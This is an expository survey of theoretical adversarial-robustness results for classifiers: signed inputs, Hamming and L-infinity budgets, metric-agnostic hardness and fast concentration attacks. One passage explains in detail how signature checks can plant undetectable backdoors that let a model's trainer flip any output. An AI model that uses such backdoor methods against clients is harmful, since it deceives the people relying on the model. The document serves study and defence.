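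The last row of the table shows where the defence stops working. An attacker allowed enough changes can generate a key pair, insert the new verification key and sign any image, without forging a signature and with very little computation. If the encodings of unrelated keys differ in about half of their positions, the old and new encodings are about 5,000 changes apart. The attacker needs to make only about 4,000 of these, because the decoder corrects the remaining 1,000 to match the new key. Changing 20 image bits and at most 512 signature bits brings the total to around 4,500. The theorem gives no guarantee between 1,000 changes and this figure, and an attacker might need fewer changes by generating many keys and choosing one whose encoding is unusually close to the original.

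A better code would raise the limit, but suitable codes can correct just under a quarter of the encoded bits, according to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). A longer encoding also raises the number of correctable errors. The code is needed because everything, including the verification key, is inside the examples. If the classifier instead received a trusted key from outside the input, attackers could not replace it, and the limit would disappear.

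### When no efficient learner can do better

By Theorem 8, h_n is vulnerable to unbounded attackers, but another classifier for the same problem might not be. Suppose Q has a classifier g that is robust against every attacker with budget b. Then applying g to the image and ignoring the signature and key is just as robust, because an attacker with budget b can alter at most b bits of the image. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for images, where human vision suggests that a robust classifier exists. A critic could therefore say that the signatures only make up for a poor choice of h.

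Their answer is Corollary 9, or Corollary 7 in the published version. It applies the construction to a robust-hard problem, for which no efficient learner finds an information-theoretically robust classifier, even though one may exist. According to the corollary, every polynomial-time learner L for the resulting problem satisfies

AdvRisk(L; b(n) + ℓ(n)) ≥ 1 − negl(n),

while h_n still has a computational risk of at most α against attackers whose budget is linear in n.

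The printed bound cannot be right for a problem with two equally common labels. A learner can ignore its training data and output a classifier that always answers 0. This classifier is wrong on half of the examples, and no attacker can change its answer, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. With k labels, a classifier that always gives the most common one is wrong at most 1 − 1/k of the time. The published version by Garg and colleagues repeats the bound of 1 − negl(n) in both the corollary and the definition of a robust-hard problem.

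The papers cited for the existence of robust-hard problems prove a weaker bound. Degwekar and colleagues construct problems with two balanced labels in which an efficient attacker alters the inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier labels at most 1/2 + negl(n) of them correctly. Similarly, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, show that robust accuracy stays close to chance, under a standard assumption from number theory. An earlier paper, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), covers only statistical-query algorithms, which receive estimates of averages over the data instead of individual examples. The bound that can hold for two balanced labels is therefore

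AdvRisk(L; b(n) + ℓ(n)) ≥ 1/2 − negl(n).

The classifier that always answers 0 shows that no general bound for such problems can exceed 1/2.

Garg and colleagues say the corollary follows from Theorem 8 and the definition of a robust-hard problem, but the argument needs another reduction to get from the theorem's particular classifier h_n to the corollary's claim about every efficient learner. Given a learner L for the signed problem, one can build a learner for Q. It attaches fresh keys and signatures to its training examples, which anyone can do, and runs L on them to get a classifier g. To label a new image, it signs the image with a fresh key and applies g.

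Since Q is robust-hard, some attack on this new learner succeeds by changing x to x′. An unbounded attacker can use the same attack against g in the signed problem by computing a signing key that matches the verification key in the input and signing x′ with it. Because g cannot distinguish the result from an honestly signed x′, the attack works equally well, with at most ℓ(n) extra changes.

The reject symbol ★ causes a further complication, because some of the problems that Degwekar and colleagues construct become easy once a learner may reject. Their classifiers must answer 0 or 1, whereas the robustness game also allows ★. In one of these problems, every genuine input belongs to a set that an efficient learner can work out from examples, so the learner can reject everything outside it. Attackers cannot turn a genuine input of one label into a genuine input of the other within the budget,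 so even unbounded attackers lose.

Another of their problems, based on one-way functions, avoids this. Each input starts with a bit that gives its label. The rest of the input also determines the label, but only someone with a secret key can read it there. If an attacker flips the first bit, an efficient learner cannot distinguish the result from a genuine input with the other label, so it cannot reject the altered input without also rejecting genuine ones.

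If a learned classifier gives the correct label to a fraction p of genuine inputs, it must give the wrong label to about the same fraction of flipped inputs. An attacker who always flips the bit therefore wins with probability about p, and one who changes nothing wins with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, up to a negligible error, so the corrected bound holds even for classifiers that can reject. Flipping the bit succeeds about 99% of the time against a classifier that is 99% accurate, so on this problem the printed bound is nearly right for accurate classifiers, though it is false for learners in general.

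The classifier that reads only the first bit has zero ordinary risk, but any attacker can defeat it by flipping that bit. Adding a signature check reduces a computationally bounded attacker's chance of winning to a negligible level, even if the attacker's budget is linear in n. Unbounded attackers can still win at least about half of the games against any efficiently learned classifier for the signed problem.

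## Signed inputs without rejection, and under other distances

Construction 7 protects a classifier by letting it refuse to label altered inputs, but some systems cannot refuse. Garg and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign classifier, which must output a label in real time even when an input looks suspicious. Without the reject symbol, the signature check no longer protects the classifier. If the classifier ignored invalid signatures, an attacker could alter the image freely. If it gave a fixed label whenever the signature was invalid, an attacker could force that label by flipping one bit of the signature.

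Garg and colleagues therefore build a second task, Construction 13 in the preprint, in which the label indicates whether the input has a valid signature.

### A task whose label is the signature

The construction starts from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a message of cr·n bits and y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The message need not have anything to do with y. The sampler then works as follows:

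1. Draw (x, y) from D and generate a signing key sk and a verification key vk.
2. Encode the message and the verification key with the error-correcting code, which gives [x] and [vk], each n bits long.
3. If y = 1, compute the signature σ = Sign(sk, x), which has ℓ(n) bits. If y = 0, let σ be a random string of the same length, and draw again if it happens to be a valid signature on x.
4. Write n copies of σ between [x] and [vk], and output the result with the label y.

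The classifier h_n decodes the message and the key, then checks all n copies. It outputs 1 if at least one of them is a valid signature on the message, and 0 otherwise.

Each part of the input blocks an easy attack. If the input had only one copy of the signature, an attacker could turn a 1 into a 0 by flipping one bit of the signature, so the input includes n copies, and damaging all of them takes at least n changes. The message is encoded because otherwise flipping one bit of x would invalidate all n signatures. The key is encoded for the same reason as in Construction 7.

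Garg and colleagues acknowledge that Construction 13, unlike Construction 7, cannot be added to an existing classifier. This is because its labels come from the signatures, which makes it closer to a signature checker than to an image classifier.

### The two halves of Theorem 14

Theorem 14 says that h_n has no ordinary risk and gives one bound for each kind of attacker.

- **Bounded attackers:** for every polynomial size limit s(n), there is a negligible function such that AdvRisk(h_n; er·n, s) ≤ negl(n).
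- **Unbounded attackers:** AdvRisk(h_n; ℓ(n)) ≥ 1/2.

The ordinary risk is 0 because a genuine input contains n valid signatures if its label is 1 and none if its label is 0.

For the first bound, let A be a bounded attacker that changes at most er·n bits. The error-correcting code then still recovers the original message x and the original key vk. There are two cases:

- If y = 1, the input started with n valid copies. A can damage at most er·n of them, and er is less than 1, so at least one copy survives. The classifier outputs 1 and A loses.
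- If y = 0, A wins only if some copy in the altered input is a valid signature on x under vk. Nobody has signed anything with this key, so A has forged a signature.

To turn A into a forger F, let F receive vk from the challenger and draw (x, y) from D. If y = 1, F gives up. Otherwise F builds an input with label 0, runs A on it and checks all n copies in A's output. If any copy is valid, F submits it as a forgery on x. F wins whenever A does, so

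AdvRisk(h_n; er·n, s) ≤ Forge(s′),

which is negligible, as in the proof of Theorem 8.

The printed proof needs two small repairs. First, F asks the challenger to sign the all-zeros message, but a forgery must be on a different message, and x might be all zeros. F never uses the signature it receives, so it can draw x first and then ask for a signature on any other message. Second, the proof concludes at one point that y = 1, where it should conclude that y = 0.

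The second bound follows from an explicit attack. If y = 0, an unbounded attacker tries all 2^ℓ(n) strings until it finds a valid signature on x, then writes it over the first copy. The attack changes at most ℓ(n) bits and makes the classifier output 1. If y = 1, the attacker does nothing and loses. The two labels are equally common, so the attacker wins half the games.

For any budget from ℓ(n) up to er·n, the risk is exactly 1/2, because the argument for y = 1 holds however much computation the attacker has. Garg and colleagues remark that a risk of 1/2 makes the classifier's decisions meaningless, since a coin toss would be as accurate. But the errors all go in one direction, because the classifier outputs 1 on every input under this attack.

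### How large the budget is

The input has 2n + n·ℓ(n) bits, so the budget er·n is the following share of it:

er·n / (2n + n·ℓ(n)) = er / (2 + ℓ(n)).

This share shrinks towards zero as the signatures get longer. In Construction 7 the share approaches er instead.

With the invented numbers from the earlier example, if the message is encoded in 10,000 bits like the key, the input to Construction 13 has 20,000 + 10,000 × 512 = 5,140,000 bits. The guarantee against bounded attackers covers 1,000 changes, or about 0.02% of the input. The same 1,000 changes were about 9% of the input in the example for Construction 7.

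As few as 1,001 copies would be enough, because an attacker limited to 1,000 changes cannot damage them all. The budget would then rise to 0.19% of the input. That share cannot rise much further with this classifier. The number of copies must exceed the budget, and each copy takes up ℓ(n) bits, so the budget is always less than 1/ℓ(n) of the input.

The guarantee is still a real one, because 1,000 changes are nearly twice the 512 that an unbounded attacker needs.

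### A majority vote removes the gap

Theorem 14 compares two kinds of attacker on one classifier, and a small change to that classifier defeats both. The derivation below is not in the paper and uses only the definitions above.

Let g_n decode the message and the key as h_n does, but output 1 only if more than half of the n copies are valid signatures. On genuine inputs either all the copies are valid or none are, so g_n also has no ordinary risk.

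Now suppose an attacker has unlimited computation and can make er·n changes. The message and the key still decode correctly. Making an invalid copy valid, or a valid copy invalid, takes at least one changed bit. To change the outcome of the vote, the attacker must do this to at least n/2 copies. But suitable codes correct less than a quarter of the encoded bits, so er·n is less than n/4, and the attacker always falls short. Therefore

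AdvRisk(g_n; er·n) = 0.

With n = 10,000, the attacker would have to alter at least 5,000 copies but can make only 1,000 changes. The result holds even if the attacker can forge signatures, so it doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption.

If a classifier outputs 1 when at least t of the n copies are valid, turning a 0 into a 1 takes at least t changes, and turning a 1 into a 0 takes at least n − t + 1. With n = 10,000 and a budget of 1,000 changes, any threshold from 1,001 to 9,000 gives zero risk against all attackers. The classifier h_n uses t = 1, so one forged copy is enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

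The n copies are in effect a repetition code for the signature. A majority vote uses this code to correct errors, but h_n does not. Like h_n, g_n contains no secrets and requires n signature checks, so a learner can output it just as easily.

The gap in Theorem 14 therefore comes from the chosen classifier, not the task. Garg and colleagues concede in their introduction that separating the two kinds of attacker on certain classifiers does not rule out an information-theoretically robust classifier for the same problem. They address this for the version with rejection in Corollary 9, which starts from a robust-hard problem. Construction 13 has no such corollary, and g_n shows that it cannot have one.

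Gluch and colleagues later summarised the signature result as giving classifiers that withstand polynomial-time attackers even though no classifier withstands unbounded ones. That description is false for Construction 13. For Construction 7, whether it is true depends on the original problem, because any robust classifier for that problem also works on the signed version.

Theorem 14 still proves that a classifier that always answers can be safe against every bounded attacker even when half of its inputs have adversarial examples nearby. This would matter to someone who had to use h_n, but anyone free to choose would use g_n.

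### Moving the signature defence to other distances

Garg and colleagues prove both of their theorems for Hamming distance and say only that their definitions can be adapted to other metrics. The definitions are easy to adapt because the distance appears in only one of the winning conditions, but the theorems are harder. Related results do not all use the same distance. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody measure the perturbations in their fast attacks by the number of changed coordinates, even when the inputs are Gaussian vectors, while Bubeck and colleagues prove their hardness result for learners under Euclidean perturbations.

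L-infinity distance causes the most obvious difficulty, because an attacker with budget ε can change every coordinate at once by up to ε. An error-correcting code doesn't help, because it tolerates only a limited number of changed coordinates. Suppose the input stores each bit of the signature and the key as a coordinate with value 0 or 1, and the classifier rounds to the nearer value. A budget below 1/2 cannot change any of these bits and a budget above 1/2 can change all of them, so neither budget allows changes to the signature while preventing changes to the key.

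Storing the two parts at different amplitudes solves this. The version below is an illustration, not a published theorem. It adapts Construction 7, so the classifier may reject.

Let every coordinate take one of the usual 256 brightness levels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let h be an image classifier with ordinary risk α. For each image x, the sampler generates a fresh key pair and signs x. It stores each signature bit as 1/2 − a for 0 and 1/2 + a for 1, and each verification key bit as 1/2 − A for 0 and 1/2 + A for 1, where A is much larger than a. The new classifier ĥ reads each bit by checking which side of 1/2 the coordinate is on. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and ★ otherwise.

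For every budget ε strictly between a and A, provided it reaches the next brightness level beyond 1/2, the two bounds are:

- **Bounded attackers:** AdvRisk(ĥ; ε, s) ≤ α + negl(n).
- **Unbounded attackers:** AdvRisk(ĥ; ε) ≥ AdvRisk(h; ε).

For the first bound, ε is less than A, so no coordinate of the key can cross the midpoint, and the classifier reads the original key. The rest of the proof is the same as for Construction 7.

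For the second bound, an unbounded attacker finds an image x′ within ε of x that h mislabels. The attacker then searches for a valid signature on x′ and moves the signature coordinates across the midpoint where necessary. No coordinate moves by more than ε. L-infinity distance is the largest change in any coordinate, so rewriting the signature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the image.

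*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a budget of 8/255, or 8 brightness steps, for attacks on CIFAR-10. If, for example, the signature bits are stored at levels 125 and 130 and the key bits at levels 0 and 255, changing a signature bit takes 3 steps and changing a key bit takes 128.

| Budget in brightness steps | What the attacker can rewrite | Bounded attacker | Unbounded attacker |
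|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | image only | needs a forgery | needs another image that fits the old signature |
| 3 to 127 | image and signature | needs a forgery | wins wherever h has an adversarial example |
| 128 or more | image, signature and key | can insert a new key and sign | can insert a new key and sign |

If the signature and the key had equal amplitudes, the middle row would disappear. Any perturbation budget large enough to rewrite the signature would also be large enough to replace the key, so a computationally bounded attacker could sign the altered image with a new key. With a smaller budget, the attacker could change neither, and even a computationally unbounded attacker would need a second image on which the old signature is valid. Such an image almost never exists if the signer applies Lamport's scheme directly to the bits of the image.

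Schemes that sign a short hash of the image are different because an unbounded attacker could leave the signature alone and look for a nearby mislabelled image with the same hash. Up to 17³⁰⁷² images lie within 8 steps of a given CIFAR-10 image, while a 256-bit hash has only 2²⁵⁶ values. A gap could then remain at equal amplitudes, but it would come from the hardness of finding hash collisions.

The L-infinity version also needs a weaker assumption than Theorem 8. Ordinary one-way functions are enough, because the length of the signature doesn't matter under L-infinity distance. But the inputs become very long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, so a Lamport signature on it with 128-bit strings would take up about 3.1 million coordinates.

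Using different amplitudes also works for Euclidean distance, although this distance grows with the number of coordinates changed. Moving 512 signature coordinates by 3 steps each gives a distance of 3√512/255, or about 0.27. Suppose the sampler also encodes the key in 10,000 coordinates, and the decoder can correct errors in up to 1,000 of them. Replacing the key then requires moving more than 1,000 coordinates by at least 128 steps each, a distance of about 15.9. Budgets between these two figures can separate the attackers, as long as they also allow for the change to the image.

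The same approach fails for Construction 13 under L-infinity distance, because a bounded attacker who can rewrite one copy of the signature can damage all n copies at once. The attacker could therefore turn every 1 into a 0 without forging a signature.

### A signature that overrides the label

A later use of signatures avoids this problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps the power to change its outputs. The company starts with an ordinary two-label classifier h and adds a signature check, which treats each input as a message m followed by a string z. If z is a valid signature on m, the new classifier returns the opposite of h's label. Otherwise it returns the same label as h.

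Only the company has the signing key, which lets it change the label of any input by replacing z with a signature on m. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even given a full description of the new classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

If h has no adversarial examples, this gives a larger gap than Theorem 14, and the classifier never rejects. A bounded attacker without the key has only a negligible chance of finding an adversarial example. An unbounded attacker can forge a signature for any input and wins every game. An attacker can do harm in Construction 13 by damaging a valid signature, but damaging z has no effect here because signatures are normally invalid.

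The change can also be small under several distances at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest hiding the signature in the least significant bits of the data. For example, a 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. This changes each of those values by at most one brightness step, so the L-infinity distance is at most 1/255, the Hamming distance at most 512, and the Euclidean distance at most about 0.09.

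Again the gap is a property of the classifier rather than the task, since h is robust on the same task. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as a threat. Its adversarial examples exist only because someone planted them, and that person can find them easily.

They also describe a countermeasure that resembles the majority vote, in which the client evaluates the suspect classifier on many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. This removes the effect of changes much smaller than the noise, and it reduces accuracy only slightly if the true labels and the data are smooth enough. The client has to know roughly how large the planted changes are.

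A second construction in the paper gives an explicit Euclidean bound. It plants a backdoor in a network built from random cosine features, and assumes certain lattice problems are hard. For inputs with d coordinates and any fixed ε > 0, the change that triggers the backdoor affects about d^ε coordinates and has Euclidean length at most about d^ε. But the company adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one original and its altered version can work out the vector and use it on other inputs.

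There appears to be no published version of Theorem 14 for L-infinity or Euclidean distance. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) says that Garg and colleagues extended the idea to other metrics, but this overstates a remark about definitions. The paper also credits the signature defence to Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, whose paper instead proves that attacks exist.

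### When the distance is unknown during training

All of these defences are designed for a distance that the defender knows. The L-infinity version above also sets its amplitudes to suit a range of budgets. Döttling and colleagues ask what happens if the defender must train the classifier before learning how the attacker's changes will be measured. They point out that no single metric describes all the changes that people fail to notice in a picture, such as altering a few pixels, shifting the image slightly or rotating it.

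Their theorem uses weighted Hamming metrics. Each coordinate i has a positive weight w_i, and the distance between two inputs is the sum of the weights of the coordinates in which they differ. The attacker must keep this distance below 1. In the metrics they consider, some coordinates have weight 1 and the others have weight 1/n, where n is the number of coordinates. The attacker therefore cannot change any coordinate of weight 1, but can change all the others together. For example, with four coordinates of weights 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, changing the last two gives a distance of 1/2, which is allowed.

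A toy version with three keys shows the main idea. The label is a bit b, and each input consists of three encryptions of b under three different secret keys. Every metric protects two of the three encryptions and lets the attacker replace the third. Each key is very long, so storing it takes up a large part of the model. There are three situations to compare:

- **The model stores all three keys.** It decrypts all three bits and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change only one of them, so the classifier is robust under every metric.
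- **The model stores one key, and the learner knows the metric.** The learner stores a key for a protected encryption. The attacker cannot touch that encryption, so the classifier is robust.
- **The model stores one key, and the attacker picks the metric after training.** The attacker finds out by trial which encryption the classifier reads and picks a metric that leaves it unprotected. Replacing it with an encryption of 1 − b costs 1/3 and changes the output.

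The classifier in the last case cannot detect the change, because it would need the other two keys to check whether the encryptions agree. Encryption helps the attacker here, unlike the signatures of Garg and colleagues, which help the defender.

The full construction has n encryptions and uses public-key encryption, so the attacker can produce new encryptions without the secret keys. The public keys are short, but each secret key has about ℓ bits. A learner might try to save space by storing a little information about every key. Döttling and colleagues prevent this by using an encryption scheme in which one can extract the entire secret key from any efficient program that distinguishes encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. The keys are random strings and cannot be compressed, so a model with room for only k keys can read at most k of the encryptions.

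The attacker finds those encryptions by querying the classifier. Starting with genuine inputs, the attacker replaces the first encryption with one of the opposite bit and estimates whether the classifier's accuracy changes. If the accuracy stays about the same, the attacker keeps the replacement. If it changes noticeably, the attacker restores the original and records the position as one the classifier reads. The attacker repeats this for all n positions. To attack a new input, the attacker replaces only the encryptions at the recorded positions and picks a metric that protects none of them.

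Learning the task from examples is still possible. Each example includes a small share of the secret keys, and enough shares together reveal all the keys, but a small model cannot store them.

Döttling and colleagues suggest n = 10⁴ encryptions, a security parameter of 10³ and keys of ℓ = 10¹⁰ bits. The resulting sizes are:

| Object | Size in bits | Approximate storage |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 10⁷ | 1.25 megabytes |
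| Robust model if the metric is known | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Size below which no model is robust if the attacker picks the metric later | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 3 terabytes |
| Model with all the keys, robust under every metric considered | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |

The paper prints 2.5 × 10¹² for the third size, but its parameters give (n/4)·ℓ = 2.5 × 10¹³. The theorem's limit is higher, at (n/2)·ℓ, which would be 5 × 10¹³.

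Rejecting suspicious inputs would not help a small classifier. Döttling and colleagues prove that its outputs on altered inputs are almost the same as on genuine inputs with the other label, so if it rejected the altered inputs, it would have to reject genuine ones about equally often.

The theorem limits model size, not computation. A learner could also store all its training data and train a new classifier once it knew the metric. The metrics are rather artificial, since they can protect any large enough set of coordinates and leave the rest unprotected. They do not describe the shifts and rotations that motivate the paper, so the result is weak evidence about images.

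The signature defence depends on the metric in a similar way. Construction 7 works because replacing the encoded key moves the input farther than replacing the signature does. If a weighted Hamming metric gave the key's coordinates very small weights, a bounded attacker could insert a new key and sign any altered image.

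## The case against: fast attacks when coordinates are independent

A signed input resists computationally bounded attackers because its parts depend on one another. For inputs with n independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that if a classifier errs on a constant fraction of inputs, say 1%, a polynomial-time attacker can make it err on 99% of inputs by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n.

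In the formal version, the n coordinates are independent random variables, such as random bits, uniform numbers between 0 and 1, or the coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector. Let h be any classifier, c the true labelling function and μ the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x). For every target ρ between μ and 1, some polynomial-time attack makes h err with probability at least ρ and changes, on average, at most

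b = (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1−ρ)))

coordinates. The theorem assumes nothing about how h was trained, so a better learning algorithm improves the bound only by lowering μ.

The attacker queries h and c and draws fresh inputs from the distribution, but needs no description of h. It succeeds when h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which is the error-region criterion.

The bound limits the average number of changes to b, whereas the robustness game sets a fixed cap. An attacker can stay within a cap of 10b by giving up when it reaches that number. By Markov's inequality, it gives up in at most a tenth of the games.

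### Steering the chance of an error

The attacker reads the coordinates from first to last and tracks p, the probability that h errs if the coordinates settled so far stay fixed and all later ones are random. p starts at μ and ends at 1 if the finished input lies in the error region, or 0 if it does not.

At each coordinate, the attacker estimates how different values would change p. It completes the input at random many times for each value and counts the errors. It then applies two rules with a threshold τ:

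1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, write in the best value found.
2. Otherwise, if the original value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.

If neither rule applies, the original value stays.

The proof treats changed and unchanged coordinates separately. A change never lowers p, apart from small sampling errors. An unchanged coordinate moves p by less than τ in either direction. These small moves have no downward tendency, because a random value leaves p the same on average and rule 2 removes only large drops. For the attack to fail, the small moves must nevertheless add up to a loss of μ. Azuma's inequality, which bounds sums of this kind, puts the probability of such a loss at no more than exp(−μ²/(2nτ²)). Setting τ = μ/√(2n·ln(2/(1−ρ))) makes this (1−ρ)/2 and leaves an equal allowance for sampling errors. (The paper uses a slightly smaller threshold.)

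The same reasoning limits the number of changes. A change under rule 1 raises p by at least τ, and a change under rule 2 leaves p at least τ higher than the rejected value would have. The average total rise is at most 1 − μ, so the average number of changes is at most (1−μ)/τ, which is proportional to √n/μ.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also apply this method to training data, treating each of the m training examples as a coordinate. If a learner's classifier errs on a chosen input with constant probability, a polynomial-time attacker can raise that probability to nearly 1 by replacing about √m examples with other correctly labelled ones.

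### The origin in coin tossing

The method comes from research on coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send a message and a fixed rule turns the messages into one shared random bit. A cheater who controls some of the parties tries to force the bit to 1. Attacking a classifier is the same problem if each coordinate is a message and the bit is 1 when the classifier errs.

In 2018, Yael Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz showed that a cheater can almost fix the bit by corrupting about √n parties. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody explain that this attack takes exponential time on protocols with long messages, and that the cheater cannot choose whether it pushes the bit towards 0 or 1. These limits arise partly because the cheater must pick each party before seeing its message. Someone who alters a classifier's input can see the original values first, and rule 2 depends on this.

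For example, suppose each of an input's n coordinates takes a special value with probability 1/n, and the classifier errs only when no coordinate does. It then errs on about 37% of inputs. An attacker who overwrites 1% of the coordinates, chosen without looking at the input, hardly raises the error rate. An attacker who looks first can cause an error by replacing only the special values, and an input contains just one of them on average.

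### How many changes, and how much computation

The factor 1/μ makes the 2018 bound weak for accurate classifiers. The bound is below n only if n exceeds (4/μ²)·ln(2/(1−ρ)). For ρ = 0.99, this requires more than about 2,100 coordinates at μ = 0.1 and about 212,000 at μ = 0.01.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) reduces the average to about √(2n·ln(1/μ)). The table compares the two bounds for ρ = 0.99.

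| Coordinates n | Initial error μ | 2018 bound on average changes | 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.1 | 1,289 (more than n) | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 46,000 (more than n) | 303 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 46,000 | 2,146 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 460,000 | 3,035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 4.6 billion (more than n) | 5,257 |

A bound above n gives no information, since nobody can change more than n coordinates.

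The running time of the 2018 attack is O(n¹²·ℓ/(μ(1−ρ))⁵), where ℓ is the number of bits in the longest coordinate value. For n = 784, the factor n¹² alone is more than 10³⁴. The exponent is larger than necessary because the proof rounds several logarithms up to powers, but even a careful implementation would be slow. With a million coordinates and μ = 0.1, the threshold τ is about 0.00002. Estimating p that precisely takes on the order of a billion random completions, and the attacker must do this for each coordinate. Every completion requires querying both h and c. The theorem rules out a kind of security proof without providing a practical attack.

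### Measuring progress by ratios

The first attack needs many changes at small μ because it measures progress by differences. If p starts at 0.001, it can fall to 0 in one step of size 0.001. Preventing this requires τ to be much smaller than μ, so each change achieves little and the attacker needs many of them.

Etesami and colleagues instead use the ratio of the new value of p to the old one. Their attacker changes a coordinate if some value would multiply p by at least e^λ, or if the original value would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less. A fall to 0 always meets the second condition, so the attacker always prevents it. With exact values of p, the attack would reach the error region every time.

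To count the changes, the proof follows ln p, which rises from ln μ to 0. Each change contributes at least λ, and each of the n coordinates loses at most λ²/2 on average through the random moves. Therefore

λ·E[number of changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Choosing λ = √(2·ln(1/μ)/n) gives the average of √(2n·ln(1/μ)) used in the table.

The earlier coin-flip example shows how the rules differ. An input has 10,000 random bits, and the classifier errs on the roughly 1% of strings with at most 4,883 ones. Setting the first bit to 0 raises p by about 0.00026. This exceeds the 2018 threshold for ρ = 0.99, which is about 0.00002, so the 2018 attack sets the bit to 0. Measured as a ratio, the rise is 2.7%, which is below the newer attack's threshold of about 3.1%, so that attack leaves the bit unchanged.

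An attacker can estimate p from samples only when p is not too small, because otherwise almost no random completion gives an error. The practical version of the algorithm stops if p falls far below μ, and Etesami and colleagues show that this rarely happens. They also prove that, in the worst case, the attack succeeds with probability at least ρ within a constant times √(n·ln(1/(μ(1−ρ)))) changes. Their tail estimate makes the constant roughly 2. In the coin-flip example, this caps the changes needed for 99% success at about 600, while an attacker who knows the shape of the error region needs 233.

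No attack can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in general, because for some error regions no closer adversarial examples exist. The same result holds when changes to different coordinates have different weights, if the squares of the weights add up to n.

### Error rates too small to exploit

The 2018 attack changes a vanishing fraction of the coordinates only if μ is well above (log n)/√n. One paragraph of the paper reverses this condition, but the theorem states it correctly. The 2019 attack runs in time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/(1−ρ), so it works for any error rate of at least 1/n^k with k fixed. This range matters for trained classifiers because, as Etesami and colleagues note, standard learning methods can make the error polynomially small in the number of training examples.

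When the error rate is negligible, the attack is too slow, so hardness can help even if the coordinates are independent. One example can be derived from the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, though neither paper on computational concentration gives it. The input is n random bits, and the true label is always 0. The classifier treats the last ℓ bits as a candidate signature on the rest and outputs 1 exactly when the signature is valid.

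A random string is almost never a valid signature, so the classifier has a negligible error rate. As with the backdoors, only an unbounded attacker can raise the error rate noticeably, by forging signatures. So if secure signatures exist, no polynomial-time attack can work at every error rate.

### Gaussian inputs under other distances

An attacker limited only by Hamming distance can change a coordinate by any amount. For Gaussian inputs, Etesami and colleagues also bound the total size of the changes, measured by L1 distance. The number of heads in n coin flips, suitably scaled, is approximately Gaussian, so they replace each of the n coordinates with n bits and apply the Hamming attack to the resulting n² bits.

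Ignoring logarithmic factors, the attack flips about n of the n² bits. Each flip moves one Gaussian coordinate by about 1/√n, so the total L1 distance is about √n. By comparison, a typical standard Gaussian vector has an L1 length of about 0.8n.

Their result for L2 distance is much weaker. The attack moves a Gaussian input by about n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while the distance at which adversarial examples exist does not grow with n. A distance of 4.7 is always enough to raise the error from 1% to 99%, but n^(1/4) is about 32 for a million coordinates. Between these distances, adversarial examples exist that this attack does not find. The 2019 paper leaves open whether a better algorithm would find them, so hardness might still help a defender under L2 distance.

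### Why searching nearby is not enough

Etesami and colleagues prove that a simpler attack, which tests many inputs close to x and submits the first one that the classifier gets wrong, fails in general. In their proof, inputs are random strings of +1s and −1s, and the classifier errs on z exactly when a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ ≤ 0, where a is a secret random string. The classifier therefore errs on about half of all inputs.

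Suppose n = 1,000,000 and the sum for the original input is 1,000, a typical size. An attacker who knew a could bring the sum to 0 by flipping 500 well-chosen coordinates. Flipping 3,000 coordinates at random usually moves the sum by about 110, and the chance that the sum reaches 0 is less than one in 10¹⁸.

The theorem covers every non-adaptive attack, meaning one that chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. Doing nothing already achieves a success rate of 1/2. If a non-adaptive attack makes polynomially many queries, all within n^(1−k) changes of x for some constant k > 0, it cannot reach any fixed rate above 1/2 for all such error regions.

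This limit also applies to an attacker who adapts its queries but tests only inputs within its perturbation budget. Until it succeeds, every answer is "no error", so the attacker could have written down all its queries in advance. An efficient attack that works for every error region must therefore query inputs farther from x than the one it finally submits. Random completions do this. When the coordinates are random bits, the first completions differ from x in about half of them.

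### Why signed inputs escape

Both papers on fast attacks also have a version for dependent coordinates, and at first sight it seems to cover signed inputs.

That version attacks a process that generates the coordinates one at a time. Whenever the attacker overrides a coordinate, the process draws all later ones to fit the new value. The theorem counts only the overrides towards the attacker's budget. If the coordinates are independent, an override does not affect later values, so the count equals the distance from an original input fixed in advance. If they are dependent, the later coordinates may all change too, and the theorem does not count those changes.

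The order of the coordinates determines what goes wrong for signed inputs. Take the earlier example, with a verification key encoded in 10,000 bits and protection against 1,000 changes:

- If the image comes before the key, the attacker can override a few pixels and let the process generate a new key and sign the altered image. This is easy, but the new encoding differs from the old one in about 5,000 places, which is far over the budget.
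- If the key comes first, it stays the same. The process must then produce a valid signature on the altered image under the original key, which is a forgery.

The theorem assumes the attacker has an oracle that draws each next coordinate correctly. In the second case, this oracle would produce the forgery, and a real attacker does not have one.

### True labels when coordinates are independent

An attack on the signature defence succeeds only if the output differs from the original label y, so moving an input into the error region may not be enough.

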